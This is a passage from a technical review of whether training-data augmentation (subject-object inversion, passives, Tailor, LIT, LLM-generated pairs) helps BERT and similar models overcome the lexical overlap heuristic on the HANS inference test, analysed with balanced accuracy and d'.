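| Training data | Entailed (%) | Non-entailed (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | d' |
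|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI only | 96 | 28 | 62 | 1.2 |
| With 101 inversions | 93 | 46 | 69.5 | 1.4 |
| With 405 inversions | 77 | 71 | 74 | 1.3 |
| With 1,215 inversions | 77 | 73 | 75 | 1.4 |
| With 405 of both kinds | 92 | 64 | 78 | 1.8 |

Inversion made BERT much more likely to answer "non-entailment" but only slightly better at distinguishing entailed from non-entailed pairs. Min and colleagues found inversion alone more effective than the combination, which is true for non-entailed pairs, but the combination has higher balanced accuracy. One plausible reason is that every inverted pair is non-entailed, which encourages a model to reject any reordering of the premise. The combined set also includes reordered sentences that the premise entails. A lead of three or four points based on five runs is uncertain, but it is a reason to include both labels in an augmentation set.

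### Why inversion may work better than passivization

Min and colleagues suggest that the word "by" limits what BERT learns from passives. Because "by" marks the change of order, the model may learn to attend to word order only when it sees that word. A sentence with its subject and object swapped has no such marker, so only its word order distinguishes it from the original.

The mix of labels is a less likely cause. Half of the passivized pairs with a transformed hypothesis are entailed, so a set of them contains half as many non-entailed pairs as an inversion set of the same size. But when the researchers trained BERT on non-entailed passives alone, accuracy was still only 36% to 45%.

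Another possibility is that passivized pairs do not contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, because the overlap is incomplete. "This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos" includes "is", "contained" and "by", none of which is in its active premise. In HANS, the passive sentence is the premise and the active one is the hypothesis, so the overlap is complete. This may be why inversion helped more than passivization even on the HANS passives, though neither helped much.

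The same reasoning could explain why inversion works better with a transformed hypothesis. An inverted sentence reuses all the words of the sentence it came from, apart from an occasional change of verb ending, but it usually shares fewer words with the original premise. For example, the premise "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection" lacks the inverted hypothesis's verb, "contain", so pairing the two does little to train the model not to rely on complete word overlap.

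### How far the added pairs close the data gap

A rough calculation shows how much the inverted pairs change the evidence in the training data. MNLI has 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, a ratio of about 8:1. Adding n inverted pairs changes the ratio to

2,158 / (261 + n).

The ratio is 2,158/666 ≈ 3.2 with n = 405 and 2,158/1,476 ≈ 1.5 with n = 1,215. The same calculation works for the combined sets if we assume that half of each set is inversion and that the passives don't count.

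| Added set (transformed hypothesis) | Inverted pairs | Supporting pairs per contradicting pair | Accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.3 | 28 |
| Both kinds, 101 examples | about 50 | 6.9 | 32 |
| Inversion, 101 examples | 101 | 6.0 | 46 |
| Both kinds, 405 examples | about 200 | 4.7 | 64 |
| Inversion, 405 examples | 405 | 3.2 | 71 |
| Both kinds, 1,215 examples | about 610 | 2.5 | 71 |
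| Inversion, 1,215 examples | 1,215 | 1.5 | 73 |

Accuracy rises with the number of inverted pairs, whether or not the training set also includes passives. The combined sets probably scored lower on non-entailed pairs because they had half as many inversions, not because the passives hurt accuracy.

Nearly all the improvement comes by the time the ratio reaches 3:1. Halving the ratio again adds two points and leaves 27% of the pairs wrong. So a shortage of counterexamples explains a large part of BERT's failure, but adding more of the same kind does not fix the rest. BERT did very well with the 30,000 HANS-like pairs, which add 15,000 pairs to each side and bring the ratio to about 1.1:1. But those pairs cover every construction in the test, not just one.

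The calculation is approximate because it treats "contain" and "contains" as the same word and counts the 133 contradicting pairs that a model can handle by noticing a missing "not". Without those pairs, the ratio starts at about 17:1. Adding 405 inversions brings it to 4:1, and adding 1,215 brings it to 1.6:1. Min and colleagues also give the size of the MNLI training set as 297,000, not 392,702. If they trained on only part of MNLI, there were fewer pairs of both kinds to begin with, and the additions had more weight.

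Some evidence also suggests that an imbalance in the fine-tuning data is not the only source of the heuristic. *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* fine-tuned BERT on SWAG, where the task is to choose the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. Word overlap is almost useless for this task, since a model that used only overlap scored 26%, close to the 25% expected by chance. BERT scored 81% on the ordinary SWAG development set, but its accuracy fell to 28% when one of the wrong continuations was replaced with a copy of the opening sentence that had its subject and object swapped. BERT favoured overlapping sentences even though its fine-tuning data had not rewarded this. If the preference comes partly from pretraining, fine-tuning on equal numbers of pairs that support and contradict the heuristic may not be enough to remove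 it.

### Wrong labels and implausible sentences

Automatic inversion sometimes produces a wrong label. Min and colleagues labelled inverted pairs neutral, but if the buyer met the seller, the seller met the buyer. Verbs such as "marry" and "resemble" cause the same problem. The researchers note that this noise did not hurt accuracy on MNLI. That is weak evidence that the labels are good, because even the largest augmentation set is only 0.3% of the training data.

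The procedure also does nothing to keep sentences natural. It turned "The carriage made a lot of noise" into "A lot of noise made the carriage", and another example, in which paintings contain a collection, makes little more sense. A model could reject such hypotheses as absurd without comparing them to the premise.

HANS can test whether a model has learned only to reject absurd sentences, because its swapped sentences are as plausible as the originals. Such a model would not improve on HANS, so the rise from 28% to 73% must have another cause. Absurd examples may still be inefficient, because a model can get them right without learning anything about word order. None of these studies directly compared plausible and implausible inversions.

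### Tailor and LIT

The parse-tree search finds only simple clauses. To handle a wider range of sentences, Ross, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Tailor*, trained a text generator to rewrite sentences according to who does what to whom. Their system first marks the phrases of a sentence by role, such as the agent (the doer) and the patient (the one affected). It then swaps the phrases in those two roles and generates a new sentence. For example, "A crowd of people is outside watching a surfer" becomes "A surfer is outside watching a crowd of people".

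The researchers used Tailor to add 10,987 pairs to SNLI, an increase of about 2%. Each new pair uses an original hypothesis as its premise. To compare this with Min and colleagues' method, they trained 20 RoBERTa-base models on each version of the data. The table gives the models' accuracies in percent and a d' calculated from them.

| Training data | SNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | HANS, balanced accuracy | d' |
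|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 91.1 | 99.0 | 30.5 | 64.7 | 1.8 |
| With Min and colleagues' method | 91.0 | 95.8 | 39.2 | 67.5 | 1.5 |
| With Tailor | 91.1 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 70.5 | 1.1 |

Ross and colleagues conclude that Tailor improves robustness more than the earlier method, and balanced accuracy supports this. But d' falls, which suggests that much of the gain may come from answering "non-entailment" more often. The first d' is sensitive to small changes because 99% is close to 100%, but the comparison between the two augmented models does not have that problem.

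Tailor can also generate ungrammatical sentences. One new hypothesis read "For the upcoming competition is training a choir has been person", even though the researchers had already used a language model to score the generated sentences for fluency and discarded the worst quarter.

Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, used a grammar that linguists wrote by hand over more than twenty years. LIT parses a sentence into a representation of its meaning, edits the representation, and generates the sentences that the grammar allows for it. The language model GPT-2 then picks the most natural one. The method reduces the risk of ungrammatical sentences but not of absurd ones. LIT could transform both sentences in 21% of MNLI pairs.

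LIT can swap subjects and objects, but Li and colleagues tested it with other changes, including passives, changes of tense and the addition of "may". For instance, "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing piano" by the corpus's standards, but "Alice may be driving a car" does not, so LIT's rules would relabel that pair as neutral. Experts agreed with 79% of the labels in a sample of 100 pairs. They agreed with 92% of the labels where the transformation should preserve the original label and 76% where it should change it.

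Adding the transformed pairs to MNLI raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on new pairs with "may" from 15% to 99%, while its MNLI accuracy stayed at about 90%. But every such pair in the new data is neutral, so a model can label them correctly just by spotting the word "may". Li and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Inversion carries a similar risk if all the reordered sentences in a training set have the same label.

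### Adding structure to existing sentences

A model might also learn to use syntax from ordinary MNLI pairs if the training text made the structure explicit. *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* adds notes to the sentences without changing the number of pairs. It follows "Someone takes the drink, then holds it" with markers showing that "takes" is a verb, "Someone" its agent and "the drink" its object, and then does the same for "holds". It annotates up to three verbs per sentence, and only during training, so the trained model runs without annotations.

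The method did not raise HANS accuracy for every model. The table gives average percentages over five runs, with entailed and non-entailed pairs together.

| Model | Training sentences | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Plain | 62.9 | 52.1 | 56.0 |
| BERT | Annotated | 69.8 | 53.5 | 58.3 |
| XLNet | Plain | 70.2 | 53.6 | 66.5 |
| XLNet | Annotated | 71.5 | 55.4 | 66.6 |
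| RoBERTa | Plain | 83.3 | 64.6 | 68.1 |
| RoBERTa | Annotated | 82.1 | 61.8 | 66.3 |

BERT's gain of 6.9 points on lexical overlap is the largest, but it could be due to chance. The standard deviations were 7.8 points without annotation and 5.6 with it, which gives the difference a standard error of about 4.3 points. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining than BERT, started much higher and did slightly worse with the annotations, as one would expect if it already extracted most of the structure they supply. The annotations leave the ratio of supporting to contradicting pairs at 8:1, so even a model that recognizes the structure gains little in training by using it.

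### Training pairs written by language models

Large language models can write NLI pairs in any quantity, but pairs that imitate MNLI have the same imbalance. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to write a premise and hypothesis for a given label. They generated 1.8 million pairs and counted those in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis.

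| Source | Entailed overlap pairs | Other overlap pairs | Ratio | Overlap pairs as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2,139 | 241 | 8.9:1 | 0.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 24,360 | 2,194 | 11.1:1 | 1.5% |

Because the generated data has more overlap and a somewhat stronger link between overlap and entailment, Zhang and Pavlick expected it to make classifiers rely more on the heuristics. They took classifiers trained on different amounts of MNLI and trained them further on up to 73,080 generated pairs. They predicted that MNLI accuracy would rise as HANS accuracy fell, but this pattern appeared clearly only for the classifier that had started with 20,000 MNLI pairs. In most settings, though, extra MNLI pairs improved HANS accuracy more, or reduced it less, than generated pairs did.

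They also built a deliberately biased set in which all the entailed pairs had complete overlap and none of the others did. It drove accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs towards zero. So the balance of examples does affect the heuristic, but the ordinary generated data was not skewed enough to have a consistent effect. Improving on MNLI would require instructing the language model specifically to generate overlapping pairs that are not entailed.

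*Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) uses a language model in a more targeted way, to alter SNLI examples, and fine-tunes ELECTRA-small on the results. This raised accuracy on altered examples, including kinds of alteration not used in training, without lowering accuracy on the standard test.

The difficulty of generated examples matters as well as their number. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned commercial models on 10,000 SNLI pairs, replacing up to 1,500 of them with generated ones. They had a model label each generated pair eight times and kept only the pairs for which all eight answers agreed. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy in percent on two groups of other NLI tests, neither of which includes HANS.

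| Training data | Five easier tests | Six harder tests |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 79.6 | 59.6 |
| With short, simple generated pairs | 83.3 | 58.8 |
| With long, complex generated pairs | 82.2 | 60.9 |

Complex pairs also raised accuracy on the harder tests for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 65.9% to 68.7%, but lowered it for Cohere's Command R, from 59.5% to 58.2%. The complex pairs were harder to label, too. When Stacey and colleagues checked 50 pairs of each kind by hand, they disagreed with the labels on 4% of the simple pairs and 12% of the complex ones. A template or an inversion rule produces the label along with the sentence, but a pair from a language model needs a separate check, which is least reliable on the difficult pairs that a model most needs to learn from.

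## Checking whether gains reach constructions left out of training

Inverted training sentences cover only the subject-object swap, one of fifteen HANS constructions on which the heuristics give the wrong answer. The other fourteen can help show whether BERT fails because of a gap in its training data or a limit of the model. If the gap is the cause, inversion should improve accuracy on many of them, whereas if the model is the limit, it should fix the subject-object swap and little else.

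A model that simply answers "non-entailment" more often will improve on non-entailed pairs even for constructions left out of training, so accuracy on those pairs alone cannot show whether the model learned something that generalizes to new constructions.

| What the model took from the added examples | Untrained constructions, non-entailed | Untrained constructions, entailed |
|---|---|---|
| It should use the syntax it already represents (data gap) | Accuracy rises | Accuracy stays high |
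| It learned the trained construction only (model limit) | Accuracy barely changes | Accuracy stays high |
| It should answer "non-entailment" more often | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |

### Training on 24 subcases and testing on six

McCoy and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with their HANS-like training pairs. They divided the 30 subcases into five sets of six, each with one entailed and one non-entailed subcase per heuristic. For each set, they trained the models on MNLI plus the other 24 subcases, then tested them on the six withheld subcases.

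The next table shows the published scores, averaged over the fifteen withheld subcases with each label. For comparison, the last row gives the scores for BERT trained on MNLI alone.

| Model | Non-entailed (%) | Entailed (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 21 | 60 | 41 |
| ESIM | 35 | 71 | 53 |
| SPINN | 34 | 64 | 49 |
| BERT | 56 | 73 | 64 |
| BERT, MNLI only | 12 | 98 | 55 |

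ESIM and SPINN had scored at least 90% on every part of HANS when trained on all thirty subcases. On withheld subcases they did about as well as guessing, so most of what they had learned was specific to the constructions they saw. BERT was the only model clearly above 50%. The other three lacked BERT's kind of pretraining, so this result fits the data gap explanation, but their designs also differ from BERT's. Even BERT gained only 9 points in balanced accuracy, because its accuracy rose 44 points on non-entailed pairs but fell 25 points on entailed ones.

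The averages hide large differences between constructions. In seven cases, McCoy and colleagues withheld an entailed subcase and a closely related non-entailed one from the same training run. These are the fairest tests because BERT could not have learned which label goes with the construction.

| Withheld pair of subcases | Non-entailed (%) | Entailed (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy, MNLI only (%) |
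|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, reordered words | 97 | 100 | 98.5 | 62.5 |
| Relative clauses, reordered words | 84 | 100 | 92 | 58.5 |
| Opening adverb ("probably" / "certainly") | 84 | 96 | 90 | 54 |
| Joined clauses ("or" / "and") | 44 | 100 | 72 | 50.5 |
| Clause after a verb ("said" / "remembered") | 98 | 43 | 70.5 | 60.5 |
| Main clause ("unless" / "although") | 17 | 97 | 57 | 50 |
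| Subordinate clause ("unless" / "because") | 100 | 3 | 51.5 | 75 |

McCoy and colleagues single out the adverbs as one of the successes. "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" entails that the lawyers did so, while "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not entail that the artists did. They suggest that the other subcases taught BERT not to accept every clause in the premise, and that it then relied on the adverb's meaning. This is real transfer, but it is weak evidence about syntax. DA, which ignores word order, scored 76% and 66% on the same two subcases, presumably because it can distinguish "probably" from "certainly".

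Results on relative clauses are better evidence that BERT can use syntax it was not directly taught. While those subcases were withheld, the only ordinary relative clauses left in the HANS-like training data were in entailed pairs. A model that associated relative clauses with entailment would have judged that "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" entails "The banker called the tourists". BERT rejected 84% of such pairs, while ESIM rejected 4% and SPINN 2%.

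The bottom row shows that accuracy on one label can be misleading. BERT was always correct in predicting that sentences like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" do not entail "The senators ran". But it also predicted non-entailment 97% of the time when the clause was entailed, as when a sentence beginning "Because the banker ran" is paired with "The banker ran". The training data still contained sentences such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", which does not entail "The actors presented the doctors". BERT may have learned from these to predict non-entailment for any hypothesis taken from a clause after an opening "before", "unless" or "because".

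### When training shows a construction with only one label

BERT failed completely on passives left out of its training data. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues withheld the entailed passives and kept the non-entailed ones. BERT then scored 0% on the entailed passives, though it had scored 100% before the extra training. An example is "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors". In another experiment, they withheld the non-entailed passives and kept the entailed ones, and BERT again scored 0% on the withheld ones. In both cases, it gave every passive the label it had seen on passives during training.

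McCoy and colleagues offer the natural explanation that BERT learned to treat a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. Every passive in the added data had that label, so the rule was always correct there. The test shows that BERT adopts this rule rather than identifying who did what, but it doesn't show that BERT is unable to identify it.

By comparison, when BERT had trained only on entailed conjunctions, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" entailing "The secretaries saw the actors", it got 8% of the non-entailed conjunctions right. When it had trained only on non-entailed conjunctions, it got all of the withheld entailed ones right. So training on only one label of a construction does not always make the model fail on the other. A proper test of passives would have withheld both passive subcases together, and none of the five experiments did that.

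Transfer can also be weak between constructions that seem closely related. Three of the HANS subcases use garden-path sentences, whose opening words suggest a reading that later words rule out. BERT was tested on each of these subcases after training on the other two.

| Withheld garden-path premise | Wrong conclusion | MNLI only (%) | With the other subcases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 2 | 10 |
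| Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | 10 | 57 |
| The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0 | 7 |

*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) found broader transfer among the same three constructions on a different task. It fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 small to account for how much people slow down when they read such sentences. Training on one construction captured 54% to 73% of the human slowdown on that construction and improved the fit on the other two, though usually by less than direct training did. A model can therefore represent something common to garden-path sentences. McCoy and colleagues' results suggest that BERT did not reliably apply it to inference, at least in the one run they report per experiment.

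### Comparatives from outside HANS

All thirty subcases come from one set of templates with a shared vocabulary, so McCoy and colleagues also tried a test from *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018). It uses generated pairs of comparative sentences that differ only in word order. For example, "The woman is more cheerful than the man" contradicts "The man is more cheerful than the woman". HANS has no comparatives, and many of the new sentences are also implausible, such as one about an arrogant cat and a dog with glasses in a white dress.

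| Comparatives | Non-entailed, MNLI only (%) | Non-entailed, with HANS-like pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short sentences | 28 | 73 |
| Long sentences | 26 | 33 |

McCoy and colleagues suspect that models improved less on the long sentences because most HANS sentences are short. Rozen and colleagues found that sentence complexity also limited transfer for dative alternation.

The gain on short sentences shows that BERT became more sensitive to changes in word order in a new construction, but not that it can tell reorderings that preserve entailment from those that break it. BERT scored 100% on the entailed comparatives both before and after the extra training, so it does not seem to have simply answered "no" more often. But the entailed hypotheses in this part of the test repeat the premise word for word, so a model that accepted every exact copy and rejected every reordered sentence would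 score 100% on both labels.

Another part of the same dataset could test that. "The woman is more cheerful than the man" entails "The man is less cheerful than the woman", which reverses the two nouns. McCoy and colleagues used only the pairs in which both sentences contain the same words.

Dasgupta and colleagues trained InferSent, a recurrent network, on SNLI plus 40,000 comparative pairs. Its accuracy on new comparatives rose from 45% to over 99%, and its SNLI accuracy stayed at 85%. The test pairs followed the same patterns as the training pairs, so this was not transfer to another construction. In a follow-up, *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019) found that such a model could, in some circumstances, apply abstract rules in new contexts. The model also made errors resembling belief bias, people's tendency to let the content of an argument affect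 their judgement of its logic.

### Inversion alone

Min and colleagues ran a stricter test, because their most effective training set contained only one construction, inversion. They report its results for all thirty subcases. Each arrow below goes from the average of the 100 untreated models to the average of 15 models trained with 1,215 inverted pairs. The accuracies are from the paper, while balanced accuracy and d' are calculated here from its rounded figures.

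| HANS group | Non-entailed (%) | Entailed (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 28 → 73 | 96 → 77 | 62 → 75 | 1.17 → 1.35 |
| Subsequence | 5 → 23 | 99 → 85 | 52 → 54 | 0.68 → 0.30 |
| Constituent | 13 → 18 | 99 → 97 | 56 → 58 | 1.20 → 0.97 |

The table shows higher accuracy on non-entailed pairs in all three groups after training on one construction, but most of the gain outside lexical overlap disappears when entailed pairs are also counted. On subsequence pairs, BERT gained 18 points on non-entailed pairs and lost 14 on entailed ones, and d' fell by more than half, which is too much for rounding to explain. Rounding could explain the smaller fall in d' on constituent pairs, because accuracy on the entailed ones is so close to 100%.

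For lexical overlap, Min and colleagues infer that inversion had prevented BERT from adopting the heuristic, because the treated models did about equally well on both labels. The similar accuracies show that the strong bias towards "entailment" had gone, but d' rose only slightly, and part of that rise comes from the subject-object swap, the construction used in training. Without it, accuracy on non-entailed pairs went from 30% to 66%, while d' went from about 1.2 to just under 1.2.

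These figures have two weaknesses. First, they are calculated from rates averaged over runs, which can make d' lower than a typical model's if models differ in how readily they answer "entailment". Calculating d' separately for each run would avoid this. Second, the entailed and non-entailed subcases are not matched pairs, except for four constructions in the lexical overlap group.

| Construction | Non-entailed (%) | Entailed (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | d' |
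|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 41 → 89 | 100 → 86 | 70.5 → 87.5 | at least 2.3 → 2.3 |
| Relative clauses | 33 → 83 | 99 → 89 | 66 → 86 | 1.9 → 2.2 |
| Conjunctions | 45 → 81 | 83 → 66 | 64 → 73.5 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Passives | 1 → 13 | 100 → 67 | 50.5 → 40 | unclear → −0.7 |

The subject-object swap has no entailed counterpart. Accuracy on it rose from 19% to 100%.

#### Reordered phrases and clauses

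BERT improved a good deal on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions without having trained on them, with balanced accuracy rising by 17, 20 and 9.5 points respectively. The evidence that it discriminates better is clearest for conjunctions, where neither starting accuracy is near 0% or 100% and d' rose from 0.8 to 1.3. For prepositional phrases d' is uninformative, because the untreated models' 100% could be rounded from anything above 99.5%.

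The smallest training set gives stronger evidence of transfer than the largest. With 101 inverted pairs, accuracy on the swap itself rose by 34 points, to 53%. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose by 20 points each for prepositional phrases and relative clauses, and by 14 for conjunctions, while the corresponding entailed pairs lost between one and five points. If BERT had to learn each construction from scratch, about a hundred examples of one would hardly have improved three others this much. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard error of each gain, based on the spread among untreated models, is about 5 points or less.

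A change of threshold could still explain part of these gains. The untreated models accept most reordered sentences, so making them predict entailment less often would raise balanced accuracy even if they learned no new distinction. But the added rejections were selective. With 1,215 inversion pairs, BERT rejected 83% of the non-entailed relative clauses and only 11% of the entailed ones, so the training made it rely more on whatever it uses to separate them.

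#### Passives

Balanced accuracy on passives fell to 40%, which is worse than guessing. The treated models were more likely to reject a correct conclusion from a passive sentence than an incorrect one.

The order of the nouns may explain the mistake. "The senators were helped by the managers" entails "The managers helped the senators", which reverses the two nouns, but not "The senators helped the managers", which keeps them in place. Training on inversion teaches a model that reversing the nouns changes the meaning, and a model that applied this rule to passives would make the observed mistake. BERT cannot be using only this rule, however, because it rejected every subject-object swap but only 33% of the entailed passives, and the nouns change places in both.

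Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining may not have given it a strong enough representation of passives, so that it would need many more examples. Training on their 1,215 passivized pairs left accuracy on non-entailed HANS passives at 1%, but those pairs put the passive sentence in the hypothesis, while HANS puts it in the premise. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on HANS-like pairs that included passive premises and both labels, and it reached 100% on the whole lexical overlap group. BERT can therefore learn the HANS passives, but it is still unclear how many examples that takes and whether BERT then uses a general understanding of passives or a rule for these templates.

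#### Unbroken runs of words

The subsequence results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that inversion made BERT use its syntactic representations in general. Rejecting "The doctors saw the manager" after "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" requires identifying the judge as the subject of "saw", or at least ruling out the doctors. Rejecting "The scientist shouted" after "The managers near the scientist shouted" requires finding the subject in much the same kind of sentence. After inversion, BERT rejected 89% of the first kind of conclusion and 23% of the second. For sentences with relative clauses, the figures were 83% and 13%.

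Even these small gains on subsequences may not mean that the model is better at telling entailed cases from non-entailed ones. The table compares non-entailed subcases with entailed ones whose hypothesis comes from the same end of the premise. The subcases are not perfectly matched, but a model that relied only on where the hypothesis's words appear in the premise would treat them alike.

| Non-entailed subcase | Accuracy (%) | Entailed comparison | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
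|---|---|---|---|---|
| The managers near the scientist shouted. ↛ The scientist shouted. | 12 → 23 | The actor and the professor shouted. → The professor shouted. | 98 → 86 | 55 → 54.5 |
| The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. ↛ The senator saw the actor. | 7 → 13 | The actor and the professor shouted. → The professor shouted. | 98 → 86 | 52.5 → 49.5 |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned. ↛ The managers heard the secretary. | 2 → 50 | The artists avoided the actors that performed. → The artists avoided the actors. | 99 → 71 | 50.5 → 60.5 |

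In the top two rows, BERT became more likely to reject both entailed and non-entailed conclusions, but no better at telling them apart. Part of the gain in the bottom row is a real improvement. Min and colleagues single out that garden-path construction as the exception among the subsequence cases, and balanced accuracy supports this, though it rose by 10 points, compared with 48 on the non-entailed pairs alone. Accuracy on the other two garden-path constructions rose from 6% to 25% and from 0% to 2%.

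Min and colleagues conclude that BERT treats unbroken runs of words from the premise separately from other cases of overlap, and may need training examples of that type to improve on them. McCoy and colleagues' experiments support this for at least one construction. After training on the 24 other subcases, including other misleading subsequences, BERT rejected 93% of the withheld pairs like the one about the secretary and the senator. BERT had enough grammatical knowledge to handle these pairs, but training on inverted sentences did not lead it to use that knowledge, because no inverted sentence is an unbroken run from its premise.

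#### Whole clauses

Results on constituent pairs barely changed for either label. This would count against the data gap explanation only if swapping subjects and objects could teach a model something relevant to these pairs, and it is hard to see how it could. Whether "The actors performed" follows from a longer sentence depends on the verb that introduces it. It follows if the president "remembered" that the actors performed, but not if the tourists "said" so, and a model can identify the subject correctly while still accepting a clause that does not follow.

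A higher score on these pairs might not indicate better use of syntax. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied the same 100 untreated models that Min and colleagues used as their baseline. They blended the weights of pairs of models in varying proportions and measured whether the blends did worse on MNLI than the originals. Most of the models blended smoothly with one another, but 12 formed a separate group. Those 12 averaged 10% on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, while the rest averaged 30%. Yet the models that did well on non-entailed constituent pairs tended to be among the 12.

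Juneja and colleagues suggest that a model must detect phrases and clauses before it can adopt the constituent heuristic, so a model may avoid the heuristic simply because it makes little use of structure. They also found that models with higher accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs tended to do worse on MNLI. If they are right, training that makes BERT more sensitive to structure could improve results on lexical overlap cases but leave the constituent heuristic intact, or even strengthen it.

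### The trade-off between the two labels

The losses on entailed pairs are not unique to inversion. Juneja and colleagues found that, among the untreated models, accuracy on entailed pairs was negatively correlated with accuracy on non-entailed pairs for every heuristic. Some models are more likely than others to answer "entailment", and added examples can make a model more or less likely to do so.

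*Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) reports a similar side effect from a quite different treatment, training models to recognise sentences with scrambled words as invalid. This substantially improved accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap and subsequence pairs, without any grammatical transformation, but lowered it on entailed lexical overlap pairs. The paper calls the drop surprising and suggests that the models had stopped taking the shortcut. That would explain some loss, since a model without the shortcut has to work out pairs it used to get right by default. The loss is still a fault, because a model that used syntax properly would label those pairs as entailed.

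Min and colleagues' mixed set of 405 inversions and passives, which includes entailed reorderings, had a smaller side effect on lexical overlap pairs. The table also covers the other two groups.

| Training data | Lexical overlap, balanced (%) | Subsequence, balanced (%) | Constituent, balanced (%) | Lexical overlap, d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI only | 62 | 52 | 56 | 1.17 |
| With 1,215 inversions | 75 | 54 | 58 | 1.35 |
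| With 405 of both kinds | 78 | 54.5 | 62 | 1.76 |

The mixed set did at least as well in every column with a third as many examples. Its d' on subsequence pairs was about 0.6, roughly the same as without treatment, whereas inversion had cut it to 0.3. These are averages of only five runs, and Min and colleagues do not break them down by construction. A breakdown would be especially useful for checking whether performance on the entailed passives recovered, though passives no longer count as an untrained construction for the mixed set.

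### Whether BERT drew on abstract syntax

Min and colleagues conclude that a small number of inverted sentences "induced abstract syntactic sensitivity", which supports the Missed Connection Hypothesis. They make an exception for passives, where they think the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis may hold. The results for each construction support a narrower claim about syntactic sensitivity and a more tentative one about passives.

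BERT's failure on reordered prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions came largely from a lack of relevant training data. It improved on all three after training on a different construction, inversion, and its gains on non-entailed pairs were much larger than its losses on the matching entailed ones. The withheld-subcase experiments also support this explanation for prepositional phrases and relative clauses. But a general sensitivity to syntax should also have helped when the misleading words were contiguous, and there BERT mostly just answered "non-entailment" more often. Training on inversion made BERT less likely to treat rearranged words as entailment, and it seems to have used some knowledge of grammar to determine which rearrangements to reject.

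Such uneven transfer is consistent with later findings about the internal mechanisms of other language models. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) studied sentences in which a phrase appears away from where it is interpreted, such as "the banker who the tourists saw", where the banker is understood as the object of "saw". The study located the mechanism a model used for one such construction and transferred it to another, where it often produced the expected behaviour. Some constructions supplied more transferable mechanisms than others.

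*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) also found a shared mechanism for these constructions, implemented mainly by a few components in the early and middle layers. For words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative or similar context, the models appeared to use separate mechanisms for different constructions. Neither study examined BERT on HANS, but their results make it less surprising that training on one construction would help with some others but not all.

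The evidence for a model limit is weakest for constructions such as "unless" and "said", where accuracy stayed low because the training data lacked relevant examples. It is stronger for passives and for the garden-path sentence about the senators paid in the office, where accuracy stayed below 10% both after inversion and after training on the 24 other subcases. But BERT scored 100% on the group once the training data included the construction, so any limit is in what BERT gained from pretraining, not in what it can learn. Adding passive premises with both labels in steps, from a few dozen to a thousand, would show how many examples BERT needs. If fifty were enough, the low accuracy on passives would also look like a result of missing training data.

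## Telling a use of syntax from a new shortcut

BERT's gains after training on inverted sentences could come from an imperfect use of syntax or from a new shortcut, such as one based on the order of the nouns. We can't tell which from a higher score, because different rules can give the same answers on a test, as happened with the rules about "more than" and "less than" in numerical reasoning. The problem is easier to study in an artificial task, where the experimenter decides which features predict the label.

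### Number sequences with two competing features

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, built such a task. Each input is a sequence of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the label is 1 or 0. A "strong" feature, such as two identical adjacent numbers, always determines the label. A "weak" feature, the presence of the number 2, is easier to detect and often appears with the strong one in training. The weak feature represents cues such as word overlap, and the strong feature represents syntax.

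The researchers used four strong features of varying difficulty. They measured difficulty by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the sequences. The labels go out in blocks, and a classifier trained on the earlier blocks predicts the next one. The total cost is

Σᵢ −log₂ p(correct label of sequence i | earlier blocks).

A label that the classifier predicts with 99% confidence takes 0.014 bits to encode, and one it can only guess takes 1 bit. The table gives the number of bits needed to encode 200,000 labels, with shortened examples.

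| Strong feature | Example | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 280 |
| Begins with a duplicate | 2 2 11 12 4 | 80,000 |
| First number equals last | 2 4 11 12 2 | 120,000 |
| Adjacent duplicate anywhere | 11 12 2 2 4 | 250,000 |

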